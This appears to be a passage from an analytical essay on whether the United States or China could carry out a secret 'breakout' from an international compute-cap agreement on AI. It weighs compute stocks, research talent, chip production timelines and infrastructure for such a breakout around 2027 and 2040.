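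The United States would find it harder than China to keep a breakout secret, but it could hide more compute. It has seven times as much compute as China, so hiding the same percentage would conceal seven times as much. Its companies already develop models for months before announcing them, and an inspector might not recognize forbidden work inside a company that does similar work legally. However, thousands of employees can resign and talk to reporters, and a company that breaks the law risks its investors' money. China probably has the advantage in secrecy and the United States in speed, but there is no actual case to test either claim.

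### A breakout after years of capped compute

The present American advantage is least reliable after a long agreement. An agreement that froze each country's stock of chips would preserve the United States' sevenfold lead, but China would be unlikely to sign it. Equal caps would remove the advantage that most forecasts of an American victory depend on.

If both countries had equal compute, differences in talent would matter more. The AI Futures Project considers the possibility that China has two to four times as many talented researchers as the United States, but doubts it. By its estimate of how much additional talent speeds up research, such an advantage would make Chinese research roughly 40 to 90 percent faster. This benefit would shrink if AI systems did most of the research, because each country could run as many of them as its chips allowed.

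Both governments would also want to add chips quickly once the caps failed. According to the AI Futures Project, China might be able to make large numbers of its own chips by the early 2030s if export controls stay weak, or by the late 2030s if they become strong. Wang expects Chinese chips to take at least another decade to come close to the best American ones. China could make up for somewhat worse chips by using more of them, because it has the electricity to run them.

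The chip shortage that now holds China back may be over by 2040, when Plan A's proposed pause would end. Land, power and fast construction would then limit a breakout more than chips would, and these are the inputs a strong state can most easily command. The command argument might therefore predict a breakout in 2040 fairly well, though it predicts little about one in 2027. The United States would still have some advantage if its companies had kept more data centers and engineers busy with permitted uses of AI, since a breakout could use them from the first day.
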